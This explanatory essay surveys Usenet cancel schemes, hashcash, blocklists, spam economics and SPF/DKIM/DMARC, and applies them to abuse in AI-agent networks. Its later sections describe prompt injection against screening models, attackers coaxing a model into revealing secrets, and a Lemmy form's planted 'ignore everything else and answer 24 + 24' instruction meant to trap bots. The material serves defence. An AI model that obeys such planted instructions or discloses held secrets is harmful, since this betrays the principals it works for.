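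The volunteers tried to avoid censorship by counting copies and ignoring content. By 1999, Skirvin writes, they cancelled any message that someone had posted 20 times. For messages posted to several newsgroups at once, they added up the square roots of the number of newsgroups that each copy appeared in:

BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here *k* is the number of copies and *n* is the number of newsgroups each copy was posted to. Ten copies posted to four newsgroups each score 10 × 2 = 20, which is enough for cancellation, while one copy posted to 100 newsgroups scores only 10. Anyone could check the sum. Agents could stay below the threshold by rewording each copy.

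The volunteers also agreed on how to label their cancels. Each cancel gave the canceller's email address, so people could complain, and included an invented server name such as "cyberspam" in its Path line. An administrator who didn't want spam cancels could set their server to reject any article with that name in its Path line. But a spam cancel still named the spammer as its sender in one of its lines, as a malicious forgery would.

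This worked only as long as the volunteers were careful and others trusted them. One misconfigured cancelbot deleted everything from netcom.com, a large provider. The most active canceller in the late 1990s, a bot called Cosmo Roadkill, removed most of Usenet's spam, but Skirvin objects that its operator never answered complaints. HipCrime's excuse for releasing NewsAgent was that if one person may cancel, everyone may. Servers had no technical way to accept Lewis's cancels and refuse HipCrime's, because anyone could copy the labels.

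### Signed commands for groups

For years David Lawrence issued the commands to create and remove newsgroups in the "Big 8", the main Usenet hierarchies, and administrators set their servers to obey any command in his name. According to *pgpverify*, a manual page for the news server software InterNetNews (INN), forgers soon realised that they could create or remove any Big 8 newsgroup by using his name too. To prevent this, Lawrence began signing the commands with PGP, a program for public-key signatures.

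Lawrence's guide, *Authentication of Usenet Group Changes* (2001), explains how to authenticate these commands. The person who runs a hierarchy publishes a public key and signs each command with the private one. The signature covers the text and the header lines that specify the action, so nobody can change a signed command to create a different newsgroup. Each server's administrator decides which keys to accept and for which hierarchies. The server carries out a command if the signature is valid, and otherwise mails it to the administrator.

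The signature on an old command remains valid, so Allbery and Lindsey allow a serial number in "checkgroups", a command that lists every newsgroup in a hierarchy. A server can then refuse a list older than the one it has.

Signing spread quickly because only a few people had to sign and the main server programs added the check. By March 1997 many hierarchies were signing their commands, according to a message from Lindsey included with the software (Lawrence and Lindsey, 1998). But the 2009 standard still didn't include an official method, and some hierarchies kept using their original keys. The 2025 INN manual warns that current versions of GnuPG, a free equivalent of PGP, reject those old signatures because they rely on a weak hash function. Administrators have to run an outdated version to check them.

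This left Usenet as open to ordinary users as before. They could still post under any name, and each server could still ignore Lawrence. But it gave whoever held the key more power over the newsgroup names in a hierarchy, and it helped little in alt.*, where nobody had the authority to say which newsgroups should exist.

Agent networks could likewise let anonymous agents talk but require a signature on any order to stop, delete or hand over a resource. The agents on OpenAI's message boards devised their own signing scheme in 2026. Conventional software should check the signature before the model sees the order, because a model doing the check might treat the words "this message is signed" as proof of a signature.

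Lawrence also advises naming a key after a role rather than a person, so that someone else can take over. He couldn't fully do this himself because too many servers already had his personal address in their settings.

### Cancel-Lock: proving authorship without a name

Signed group commands need a known authority, but millions of people might want to delete their own articles. Cancel-Lock lets them do so without registering a key or a name. The author publishes the hash of a secret with the article and reveals the secret to delete it. Baeuerle (2018), in *Cancel-Locks in Netnews Articles*, gives an example, which works as follows if Alice is the author:

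1. Alice's newsreader (the program she uses to read and post) stores a long-term secret, here `ExampleSecret`. A real one would be long and random.
2. She posts an article with the ID `<12345@mid.example>`. The newsreader combines the secret and the ID with a keyed hash function to get a key for this article, which begins `qv1VXHYi`.
3. It hashes the key again to get the lock, which begins `s/pmK/3g`, and publishes the lock with the article.
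4. To delete the article, Alice sends a cancel that contains the key. Each server hashes the key, finds that the result matches the lock, and deletes the article.

In symbols, with the mandatory hash function SHA-256:

key = HMAC(secret, message ID)

lock = SHA-256(key)

Mallory can read the lock but would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a key that fits. Alice's next article has a different ID and so a different key and lock. Revealing one key therefore doesn't let anyone delete her other articles, and nobody can tell from the locks that the same person wrote them. But if Mallory steals the long-term secret, he can delete every article whose key was derived from it.

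An article can have several locks, and a key that matches any one of them is enough to delete it. A moderator and the server where Alice posted can each add a lock, which lets them remove abusive articles without impersonating her. The article itself therefore contains the list of who may delete it.

The key proves only that someone with the right to delete the article agreed to delete it. It doesn't protect the rest of the message. If Mallory's server receives Alice's cancel early, he can copy her key into a forged Supersedes article and send that to servers that haven't received her cancel yet, which will then replace her article with his. Baeuerle considers this a minor problem on Usenet, where Mallory could just as easily post a new article in her name.

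A forged replacement would be more serious in a registry of agents, where it might inherit the original entry's good ratings and send customers to Mallory. An agent could prevent this by creating a new pair of signing keys for each entry and using them to sign the text of any replacement. The entries would still have no visible link to each other or to the agent's principal. The software around the model should hold the secrets, because an attacker might talk the model into revealing them.

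Simon Lyall proposed Cancel-Lock in 1998, but it took almost twenty years to become a standard. Baeuerle notes that newsreaders were adopting it extremely slowly and that many people still used programs from before 2000. A server can add locks for users whose newsreaders don't support them, but only if it can reliably recognise those users. Meanwhile, administrators had to choose between obeying unauthenticated cancels and ignoring all cancels. America Online was already ignoring them all in the 1990s, and by 2009 many sites did, so users there could no longer withdraw their own posts.

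### NoCeM: advice instead of orders

Cancel-Lock doesn't help volunteers remove spam, because spammers don't give them the key. CancelMoose's answer was NoCeM, pronounced "No See 'Em". A volunteer publishes a signed list of articles they think nobody wants to read. Each server or reader chooses which volunteers to trust, and may delete the listed articles, hide them or ignore the list. Email blocklists work similarly.

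NoCeM solves the problem that HipCrime exploited, because a server can follow Lewis's notices and ignore everyone else's. A volunteer who makes mistakes loses followers, and a reader who objects to all filtering can see everything. But whoever writes the default settings gains much of the influence. The Gnus Manual's *NoCeM* page lists six volunteers whom the newsreader trusts by default, though users have to switch NoCeM on first. Agents' principals may be just as unlikely to change a list that comes with the software.

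Skirvin reported in 1999 that even fewer sites honoured NoCeM notices than cancels. Few newsreaders ever supported the notices, so mostly server administrators used them. InterNetNews (INN) still includes a program for processing them, and its *perl-nocem* documentation describes them as an eventual replacement for unauthenticated third-party cancels.

Administrators also responded to abuse by restricting who could post. Most forged cancels came through servers that let anyone post, and by 1999 operators were shutting down most of these servers. UUNet, a large provider, closed its own after an attack on the newsgroup that carried NoCeM notices. If a site tolerated abuse for weeks, others could threaten it with the "Usenet Death Penalty", which meant refusing all its articles or cancelling them everywhere. Most providers acted on the threat alone, but the penalty, when imposed, also blocked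 posts from innocent customers.

The remaining servers still had to filter messages. On 22 February 2024 Google stopped letting people post to Usenet or read new articles through Google Groups, and stopped exchanging articles with other servers. Google said that legitimate discussion had declined as people moved to social media and web forums, and that much of what remained was file sharing and spam. The decision shows how work can build up when every server has to deal with spam separately. As honest users leave, an operator has fewer people to serve but still has the same spam to remove. Spam was only one of Google's reasons, so the decision doesn't show that better filtering would have saved Usenet.

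Google's users could at least leave easily. They needed a new newsreader and another server, but the newsgroups kept their names and the new server would normally have the same articles. An open registry for agents could also make leaving easy by letting other operators keep full copies, though someone would still have to pay for the filtering.

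## Email spam: charging, blocking and filtering senders

On Usenet, a volunteer could cancel spam after it had spread, because servers everywhere accepted the same command. Email has no such command, and once a message reaches the recipient's own mail server, nobody else can withdraw it. Defenders therefore had to stop spam as it arrived or make it unprofitable to send.

Any mail server could send to any address without prior arrangement, and sending another million messages added little cost. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) put the cost of postal advertising at $250 to $1,000 per thousand recipients, and the cost of spam at under $80 per million. Postal advertisers therefore have to pick likely customers, while spammers earn most by writing to everyone. Recipients and their providers bear the storage costs and the lost time.

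### Postage paid in computation

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. One of them had come back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They preferred a puzzle to a fee because they did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp. Solving the puzzle might take ten seconds and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. The work per message also had to stay the same for a sender solving thousands of puzzles at once.

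Their simplest puzzle is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. With a 1,024-bit prime, the sender needs about a thousand multiplications to solve it. The recipient needs only one to check the answer, by squaring it. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient's address, so a spammer can't reuse an answer for another recipient.

Each user would keep a list of regular correspondents who could send mail without solving the puzzle. For bulk mail that people wanted, such as a conference announcement, a "pricing authority" would hold a secret shortcut to the puzzle and sell the use of it. Everyone would have to accept that authority.

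Adam Back's Hashcash, which he devised independently in 1997, did without one. Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes a stamp that anyone can make and anyone can check. If Alice writes to Bob, it works like this:

1. Alice's mail program writes a line of text containing Bob's address, the date and a random string.
2. It adds a number to the line and hashes the result. If the hash doesn't begin with 20 zero bits, it changes the number and tries again.
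3. It sends the successful line along with the message, as a stamp.
4. Bob's program hashes the line once and checks the zeros, the address and the date. It also checks that Bob hasn't received the same stamp before.

The date lets Bob's program forget old stamps, so its list of used ones doesn't grow forever.

Each attempt has one chance in 2²⁰ of success, so Alice's program needs 1,048,576 attempts on average, and each extra zero bit doubles that number. Bitcoin uses the same kind of puzzle (Cook, 2018, *What is proof-of-work?*). The time needed to make a stamp depends on the computer. In tests reported in *6. Email Path Verification (hashcash benchmarks)* (2003), a 400 MHz Macintosh made 270,000 attempts a second, enough for a 20-bit stamp in about four seconds. A much older model made 1,000 a second and would have needed over 17 minutes. A stamp that barely delays a spammer with new equipment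 could therefore take so long on an old machine that its owner can't send email at all.

### How high the price would have to be

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how long a computer must work on a stamp for each email to stop spam. They first consider a spammer who buys computers. Each costs up to a dollar a day to run, and the spammer wants to make a dollar a day in profit from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, so a machine would need to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in two dollars. To limit each machine to that number, a stamp must take 86,400 / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds to compute.

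But spammers were already using other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assume a million hijacked machines, and want spam to fall to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail, which was then about 25 billion messages a day:

emails allowed per machine = 0.01 × 25,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 250 a day

time per stamp = 86,400 / 250 ≈ 346 seconds

An ordinary computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so computing a day's stamps would take it almost six hours. Many people also send mail in bursts. Laurie and Clayton checked the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that hourly limits would inconvenience 5% or 13% of them, depending on which calculation set the limit. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

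Adam Back answered this in a message to a cryptography mailing list, quoting the Hashcash FAQ's point that without stamps, a hijacked machine is limited only by the speed of its internet link. A typical home connection could send 25 messages a second, and a stamp that took half a second to compute would cut that to two. That is still more than 170,000 a day, hundreds of times Laurie and Clayton's limit. A contributor to the Hashcash users' list calculated in *Speed problem with 1.03 on Mac G4* that even with 24-bit stamps, a fast machine could send about 9,000 emails a day.

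Others proposed requiring more computational work from some senders than from others. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, would require proof of work only for mail that a filter suspects is spam. Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, requires more work from new senders and anyone recently caught spamming than from everybody else. In Liu's simulation, a spam email took 349 seconds of work on average and a legitimate one took 52.

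That is a large improvement, but 60 honest emails would still take 52 minutes a day. The simulation also assumes a filter that catches 99% of spam, the top of the range that vendors advertised, and with a filter that good, most recipients could just delete the spam. Newcomers would have to do most of the work. Liu cites a finding that over 95% of mail from previously unseen addresses was malicious, which justifies requiring so much work from new senders but doesn't help an honest person setting up their first mail server.

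Hashcash never became compulsory. In reply to the critique, Back explained that he used stamps to keep filters from wrongly blocking legitimate mail, and that he didn't reject mail without them.

### When reading costs more than sending

Dwork and Naor wanted to protect people's attention, but an agent's principal also pays for computing, because the agent runs a large model over every message it reads. A model with 100 billion active parameters does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a message of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A 20-bit stamp takes about a million hashes of a few thousand operations each, or about 3 × 10⁹ operations in total. The recipient therefore does about 65,000 times as much computation as the sender.

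To even this out, the stamp would need about 16 more zero bits, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536. That would make the old unfairness between fast and slow computers far worse. A 36-bit stamp takes 69 billion hashes on average. Specialised chips like those used in Bitcoin mining can do that in a fraction of a second, while a phone that manages ten million hashes a second would need almost two hours.

A stamp that takes less computation could still protect an agent from someone trying to exhaust its budget, provided that ordinary software checks the stamp before the model reads anything. Back describes an interactive version in which the recipient's server sets the puzzle, makes it harder as its own load rises, and can skip the stamp when load is low. The interactive version didn't suit email, because a message may pass through several servers and the recipient has no channel for sending a puzzle back,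 but agents that connect to each other directly do have such a channel. Setting a fresh puzzle each time also stops an attacker from stockpiling stamps. Back thought a determined attacker might spend a year doing this in order to overload a server on a single day.

Honest and abusive senders would be harder to tell apart by volume among AI agents than on email. Laurie and Clayton wanted the two groups to differ by many orders of magnitude, and found a factor of four to eight. An honest agent might write to 200 hotels to plan one weekend, which would look like spam on email. Letting messages between known partners through freely, as in Dwork and Naor's scheme, would help, but the 200 hotels are strangers to the agent.

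Senders could also post a bond, a sum of money they forfeit if the message turns out to be abusive. Liu mentions such proposals for email. A bond costs an honest sender little, unlike a fee. In slides for their 2004 talk, Laurie and Clayton estimated that a fee of even one cent per email would come to $91 billion a year. But with a bond, someone has to hold the money and judge complaints, and a recipient who keeps forfeited bonds has a financial incentive to complain.

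### Blocklists

Most mail servers refuse some senders outright. They usually recognise them by their IP address, the number that identifies a computer's connection to the internet. Operators of blocklists collect the addresses of known spam sources and publish them through the Domain Name System, because every mail server already knows how to query it. Suppose a computer at 192.0.2.99 connects to Bob's mail server, which uses a blocklist at bad.example.com. The lookup follows the steps that ZyTrax sets out:

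1. Bob's server reverses the four parts of the address, which gives 99.2.0.192.
2. It adds the name of the list, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. It asks the Domain Name System for the address belonging to that name.
4. If the answer is 127.0.0.2, the sender is on the list. If no such name exists, it isn't.

The value 127.0.0.2 is only a code, and *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) forbids servers from treating it as a real address. It also recommends a second record that gives the reason for the listing. Bob's server can pass that reason on to the rejected sender.

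The list's operator chooses which addresses to include, and Bob's administrator chooses which lists to consult and whether a listing means rejection or just counts against the message. NoCeM divided the decision in the same way on Usenet. One of its veterans, Chris Lewis, later helped write a guide for blocklist operators, *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012). Egressif, a vendor, notes that some operators list whole networks and accept the "collateral damage", and that the guide requires them to disclose it. The guide also warns against demanding money to remove a listing.

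Blocking a server's address can harm innocent senders because many customers of one company may send mail through the same server. Liu points out that a sender's reputation could suffer from the conduct of everyone who shared their network resources. An innocent sender can complain to the list's operator, but has no contract with the operator or with Bob. Blocking by domain name avoids some of this harm, once servers can check the domain with the later systems SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

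Blocklists also changed how spammers worked. Kanich and colleagues write that once servers began to refuse spammers' addresses, spammers needed a supply of computers with clean records, which drove them to build large botnets. One blocklist the researchers monitored in 2008 held between four and six million addresses at a time.

Agents will often run into the shared-address problem, since many run on rented servers in data centres. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published a letter from an AI agent that had spent twenty hours trying to earn a few dollars online (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier, 2026). By the agent's account, GitHub refused its data-centre address, while six of its seven emails to other servers got through. It declared itself an AI in every post, but websites refused it just as they would a bot that hid the fact.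 This is one agent's story, and some of the sites may have good reasons to refuse all bots. If this experience is common, it gives operators of honest agents a reason to stop declaring them as AIs. A blocklist for agents could list principals instead of addresses, which would avoid blocking others who share an address but would require agents to reveal whom they act for.

### Filters that learn

A content filter judges the message itself. The classic kind learns from two piles of mail, one that people have marked as spam and one that they have kept. It counts how often each word appears in each pile, and multiplies the odds that a new message is spam by one ratio for every word it finds:

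odds after reading = odds before × P(word 1 | spam) / P(word 1 | honest) × P(word 2 | spam) / P(word 2 | honest) × …

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. The message contains the word "refill", which appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, so the odds are multiplied by 20. It also links to a domain registered yesterday, as 30% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail do, which multiplies the odds by 30. They are now 600 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%. This method treats the clues as independent, which they aren't, but it can still sort mail well. Newer filters use larger models and the sender's history, and most still learn from examples that people have labelled.

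Someone must keep reading spam, and some of it always gets through, as GNU's *Hashcash* manual page points out. A large provider has an advantage here, because millions of users press its "spam" button.

Spammers responded by varying their wording. Storm, the botnet that Kanich and colleagues studied, gave each hijacked machine a template and lists of words to fill the gaps, so that no two messages were identical. Varying the wording didn't help much against the big providers. Of every 100,000 pharmacy advertisements sent to the researchers' test accounts, about seven reached the inbox at Gmail, two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filtering appliance, on a slightly permissive setting, let through 131. The researchers warn against ranking the services on the results of a single campaign.

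A language model can do much better than Storm's templates. It can write a plausible note from a supplier that contains no suspicious words, and vary the text for each recipient. In the example above, the factor of 20 for "refill" then shrinks to about 1, so the odds that the message is spam fall from 600:1 to 30:1, a probability of about 97%. If the filter rejects mail only above 99%, the message gets through.

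Having a model write each message separately costs money, but probably not enough to deter spammers. A million messages of 200 tokens each would cost $80 at 40 cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model. That is about what spammers paid to send a million messages in 2008, so the sender's costs would double and the better text would have to bring in twice as many replies. However fluent the text, a fraudster still needs the recipient to open a link, pay into an account or call a number, and the filter can check the link, account or number against past complaints.

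Unlike the filters used for email, a language model that screens messages for an agent is open to prompt injection. It is safer to use a separate model that has no tools and can only return a score, so that a successful attack gets only one message delivered. The agent that reads the message still needs its own protection.

Some websites use the same trick against bots. In a second letter that Schneier published, another agent reported reading 257 application forms for Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. Eight contained an instruction meant only for bots. The largest forum's form told them to ignore everything else and answer 24 + 24. A careless bot writes 48, which reveals that it is a bot. The agent conceded that this catches only naive models.

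### What a spam email earned

Kanich and colleagues wanted to measure how many people buy from spam, which normally only spammers could do. Instead of sending spam themselves, they joined Storm, a network of hijacked computers. Storm's operators sent orders to these machines through intermediate computers, and the researchers ran eight of the intermediates. When an order to send spam came through, they changed the links to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised site, which recorded attempted purchases but took no card details.

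Over 26 days in 2008, the results for the pharmacy campaign were:

| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders, one per 12.4 million emails, would have brought in $2,731.88, or close to $100 each. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so the whole campaign may have brought in $7,000 a day, or about $9,500 on days when it was active. At the going rate for spam, sending 350 million emails would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times the revenue from the 28 orders. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators probably ran the campaign themselves, since a customer paying the market price would have lost money.

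Estimates based on 28 sales are uncertain, and the paper strongly cautions against using its rate in other settings. But the figures suggest that spammers' margins are thin, so a modest extra cost could matter.

### The weak point was the bank

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of their business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and grouped those selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software by the organisation behind them. They then placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money and who shipped the goods.

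A single sale made through spam could involve many parties. In one case, the Grum botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra that linked to a domain registered in Russia, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money. The pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days after the order.

Thirteen banks handled all 76 orders whose payments could be traced. Weighted by spam volume, three banks served over 95% of the goods. Domain registration was also fairly concentrated, with one Russian registrar responsible for almost 40% of domains. But a bank was harder to replace than a domain or a server. A new domain could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies rented out servers. Getting a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. Banks also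 held back part of a merchant's revenue to cover complaints, typically 10% for three to six months, and a merchant who lost the account could lose that money.

These prices also help to judge computational postage. At Storm's rate of sales, an email earned about 0.0008 cents. If each email needed Laurie and Clayton's 346-second stamp, a hijacked machine could send 250 a day and would bring in 0.2 cents. Levchenko and colleagues report that criminals sold control of computers in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand, so each machine would pay for itself in three to five days. This rough calculation ignores other costs, but it suggests that even a stamp requiring too much computation for honest users might not have ended spam.

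Card companies and the owners of copied brands soon put the idea about banks into practice. An investigator would buy a counterfeit product, identify the bank from the transaction and complain to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales organisations for two years and found that a focused campaign had decimated online sales of counterfeit software by credit card. Microsoft began its complaints in November 2011. Slides by Savage (2013) report that 90% of the organisations selling the software closed. They also quote a leading seller who wrote in January 2012 that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software). Pharmacies faced less thorough action and suffered less, though some closed.

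Merchants adapted here as well. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that learned to spot investigators' test purchases and refuse them while letting real customers through. Targeting payments did leave email as open as before, since anyone could still run a server and write to a stranger without giving a name. But it also gave card companies more say over what people may buy, and Levchenko and colleagues noted that some of the goods might be legal in the banks' countries.

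### Does agent abuse have a comparable weak point?

Agents that sell fake goods to people also need card payments, so the same complaints should work against them. But much other abuse involves no sale. Storm ran two campaigns that sent about 124 million emails to trick people into installing its software, and 541 recipients installed it. Storm gained computers instead of money, so no bank could have intervened. An agent that rigs a rating system or takes over a registry may have no customers either.

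Agents may switch payment systems more readily than people did. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked customer records of a service that attacked websites for a fee. When the service lost access to PayPal and turned to Bitcoin, customers who had used ordinary payments were unlikely to switch. The change wouldn't inconvenience an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet. The first agent that wrote to Schneier reported that Stripe, PayPal and similar services were useless to it because their payments took two days to settle, while a marketplace for agents accepted a cryptographic key the agent had generated thirty seconds earlier.

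Companies that sell access to AI models are a more likely weak point. Only a few companies offer the strongest models, and they can close an abuser's account. But the banks mattered because they were both few and hard to replace. Closing a model account does little if the abuser can open another in minutes, and an abuser who runs a downloaded model doesn't need an account.

A registry could create that replacement cost on purpose by copying the banks' holdback. Each principal would leave a deposit for several months and forfeit it if their agents were caught spamming or impersonating others. Someone who wanted ten thousand fake principals would need ten thousand deposits. The registry wouldn't have to know anyone's name. But people without the money couldn't join, and whoever ruled on complaints would decide who lost their deposit.

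## Email sender authentication: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

A blocklist or filter can use a sender's past conduct only if the receiving server can identify the sender. Originally, the server could verify only the IP address of the computer that connected to it, and a sender could make up every name in the message. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, now let the server check which domain (the part of an email address after the @) a message comes from. Senders were slow to adopt them until Google, Yahoo and Microsoft began to refuse bulk mail that failed the checks.

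### Two sender addresses, both easy to forge

An email has two sender addresses. The sending server gives the first, called the envelope sender, before it transmits the message, and failure notices go to that address. The second is the one people see, in the message's From line. The original email protocol did not check either address.

*Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) explains that any computer could use any domain in these addresses. This had honest uses, such as letting a newsletter company send mail in a hotel's name or a mailing list pass on a member's message with the member's address still on it. But a fraudster could just as easily ask for a deposit in the hotel's name.

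### SPF: a list of permitted servers

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. The owner publishes the list in the Domain Name System (DNS), where any receiving server can look it up. Kitterman gives this example:

`v=spf1 +mx a:colo.example.com/28 -all`

The item "+mx" permits the servers that receive the domain's mail. The next item permits the block of 16 IP addresses that contains colo.example.com's address, and "-all" rules out every other address. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the record for the envelope sender's domain and checks whether it permits the connecting address. The owner of a domain that never sends email can publish a record that permits no servers.

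A receiving server can then judge senders by domain instead of by a shared IP address. But SPF checks only the envelope sender. Mallory can use his own domain there, pass SPF, and still put the hotel's address in the From line.

### DKIM: a domain's signature

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a public-key signature to the message. The sending server signs hashes of its text and some of its header lines, and names the domain it is signing for. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from DNS and checks the signature. A domain can publish several keys under different labels, so the hotel could give its newsletter company a separate key and withdraw it when the contract ends.

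A valid signature doesn't show that the From line is true, because a message can carry one from any domain, including Mallory's.

### DMARC: checking the address people see

DMARC connects SPF and DKIM to the From line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current rules. A message passes if the domain in its From line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. By default, news.example.com matches foo.example.com because both belong to example.com, but a domain's owner can require an exact match.

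The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. "p=none" expresses no preference, "p=quarantine" marks them as suspicious, and "p=reject" means the owner considers them unauthorised. The owner can also ask receiving servers for regular reports on mail that uses the domain. These reports reveal forgers and any of the owner's mail systems that still lack authentication.

Suppose the hotel owns example.com and sends mail only from 192.0.2.10. It signs its messages and publishes these two records:

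`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all`

`v=DMARC1; p=reject`

Mallory owns example.net and has set up SPF and DKIM for it correctly. He writes to Bob in the hotel's name and asks him to pay his deposit into a new account. Bob's server checks a genuine message from the hotel and Mallory's forgery as follows:

| | Hotel's message | Mallory's message |
|---|---|---|
| From line | bookings@example.com | bookings@example.com |
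| Envelope sender | bookings@example.com | mallory@example.net |
| Connecting address | 192.0.2.10 | 203.0.113.5 |
| SPF | Pass for example.com | Pass for example.net |
| DKIM | Valid signature from example.com | Valid signature from example.net |
| DMARC | Pass, since both domains match the From line | Fail, since neither domain matches the From line |
| The hotel's policy | Doesn't apply | Reject |

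If Mallory put the hotel's domain in the envelope too, SPF would fail because his server isn't on the hotel's list. He can't add a valid signature from example.com without the hotel's private key.

### How strict policies broke mailing lists

These checks assume that a message travels directly from the sender's server to the recipient's. If Bob's old university address forwards his mail to a new account, the university's server delivers the hotel's message, and SPF fails because that server isn't on the hotel's list. The DKIM signature still works if the university doesn't change the message, but a mailing list usually does change it, for instance by adding a footer.

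This became a serious problem in April 2014, when Yahoo published "p=reject" for yahoo.com to stop criminals from sending mail in its users' names. Suppose Alice has a Yahoo address, and she and Bob belong to the same mailing list at somelist.example:

1. Alice posts a message to the list. The list software adds a footer and sends Bob a copy, with Alice's address in the From line and the list's address on the envelope.
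2. Bob's server finds that SPF passes for somelist.example, which doesn't match yahoo.com. Yahoo's DKIM signature fails because of the footer.
3. The message therefore fails DMARC, and Bob's server follows Yahoo's policy and rejects it.
4. The list software concludes from the rejection that Bob's address no longer works, and unsubscribes him.

Bob loses his subscription because Alice posted a message, even if he has never used Yahoo.

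DMARC is meant to stop false sender addresses, but it has also led honest mailing lists to replace authors' real addresses. Herr and Levine report that all list software now changes the From line so that messages pass DMARC. Some lists put their own address there, while others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. DMARC then verifies the list's domain instead of the author's.

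In May 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standards for email, issued the revised DMARC standard, replacing a 2015 document that had only informational status. The new version advises against "p=reject" for any domain whose users might post to mailing lists, and forbids receiving servers from rejecting a message solely because of that policy. Herr and Levine doubt that this will help, since few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and few organisations consider how their policies affect it.

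### ARC and its planned retirement

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to repair this damage. A mailing list checks SPF, DKIM and DMARC on Alice's message before changing it, then signs a record of the results and sends it with the altered message. If the record shows that the message passed when it reached the list, Bob's server can accept it despite the later failure.

But Bob's server has to trust the list. Mallory could run a server that signs a false record that the hotel's message passed. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, conclude that receivers would have needed a reputation system covering thousands of forwarders, and that nobody built one in ten years. Receivers that used ARC kept lists of forwarders they always trusted, which worked between known partners but not across the internet. ARC also didn't record what a forwarder had changed,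 so a message could arrive with a valid chain and completely different text.

In their draft, Adams and Levine ask the IETF to declare ARC "Historic", and they discourage new deployments. According to the charter on the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)* page, ARC had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact". The charter sets November 2026 as the target for requesting approval of the change. But in *ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (2026), CaptainDNS, which sells email tools, reported in June that Apple's iCloud in practice required ARC of bulk senders and that it still mattered for mail forwarded to Gmail.

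Agents that relay one another's messages would have the same problem as ARC. They could easily sign a record of every agent that handled a request, but the recipient would still have to decide which of those agents to trust.

### DKIM2: reversible changes

The proposed successor to DKIM also uses a chain of signatures, but makes forwarders show their changes. In its November 2026 draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) requires a forwarder that alters a message to attach a "recipe" for restoring the previous version. If a list adds a footer to Alice's message, Bob's server can use the recipe to identify exactly what the list added, remove it, and check the original signature from Alice's provider.

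Each signature also covers the envelope addresses for that step, which helps against replay. Under current DKIM, Mallory can open an account at a respected provider, send himself one advertisement and mail copies of it to a million people, and the provider's signature is valid on every copy. Under DKIM2, the signed envelope shows that the provider sent the message only to Mallory, so a copy that reaches Bob without a matching chain looks suspicious.

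DKIM2 is still a working draft. According to PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained*, no mailbox provider had deployed it by August 2026.

Recipes could help agents trace planted instructions. If an agent received a request that had passed through three others, it could see which of them inserted an order to send money. But agents often summarise a text instead of adding a few lines to it. The recipe for undoing a summary would have to contain most of the original, which would make messages long and could reveal details that the summarising agent left out on purpose.

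### Why adoption was slow

SPF's first official specification dates from 2006, but many domains still had no SPF record years later. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF settings, cites surveys from the previous decade that looked for SPF records among the million most popular websites and found them for about 37% to 54.1% of the sites checked. The surveys are not strictly comparable, since one that found 47% had left out sites without a mail server.

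Neither senders nor receivers gained much by moving first. The hotel would have to find every system that sent mail in its name, including its booking software and its newsletter company, and a mistake could stop its genuine mail from being delivered. It would benefit only if receivers acted on failed checks. But receivers couldn't refuse all unauthenticated mail while around half of popular domains had no SPF record. The standards didn't require them to act either, since both SPF and DMARC let receivers decide what to do about a failure.

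Large receivers could break this deadlock because most senders needed to reach those receivers' users. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail. Kumaran (2023) reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%.

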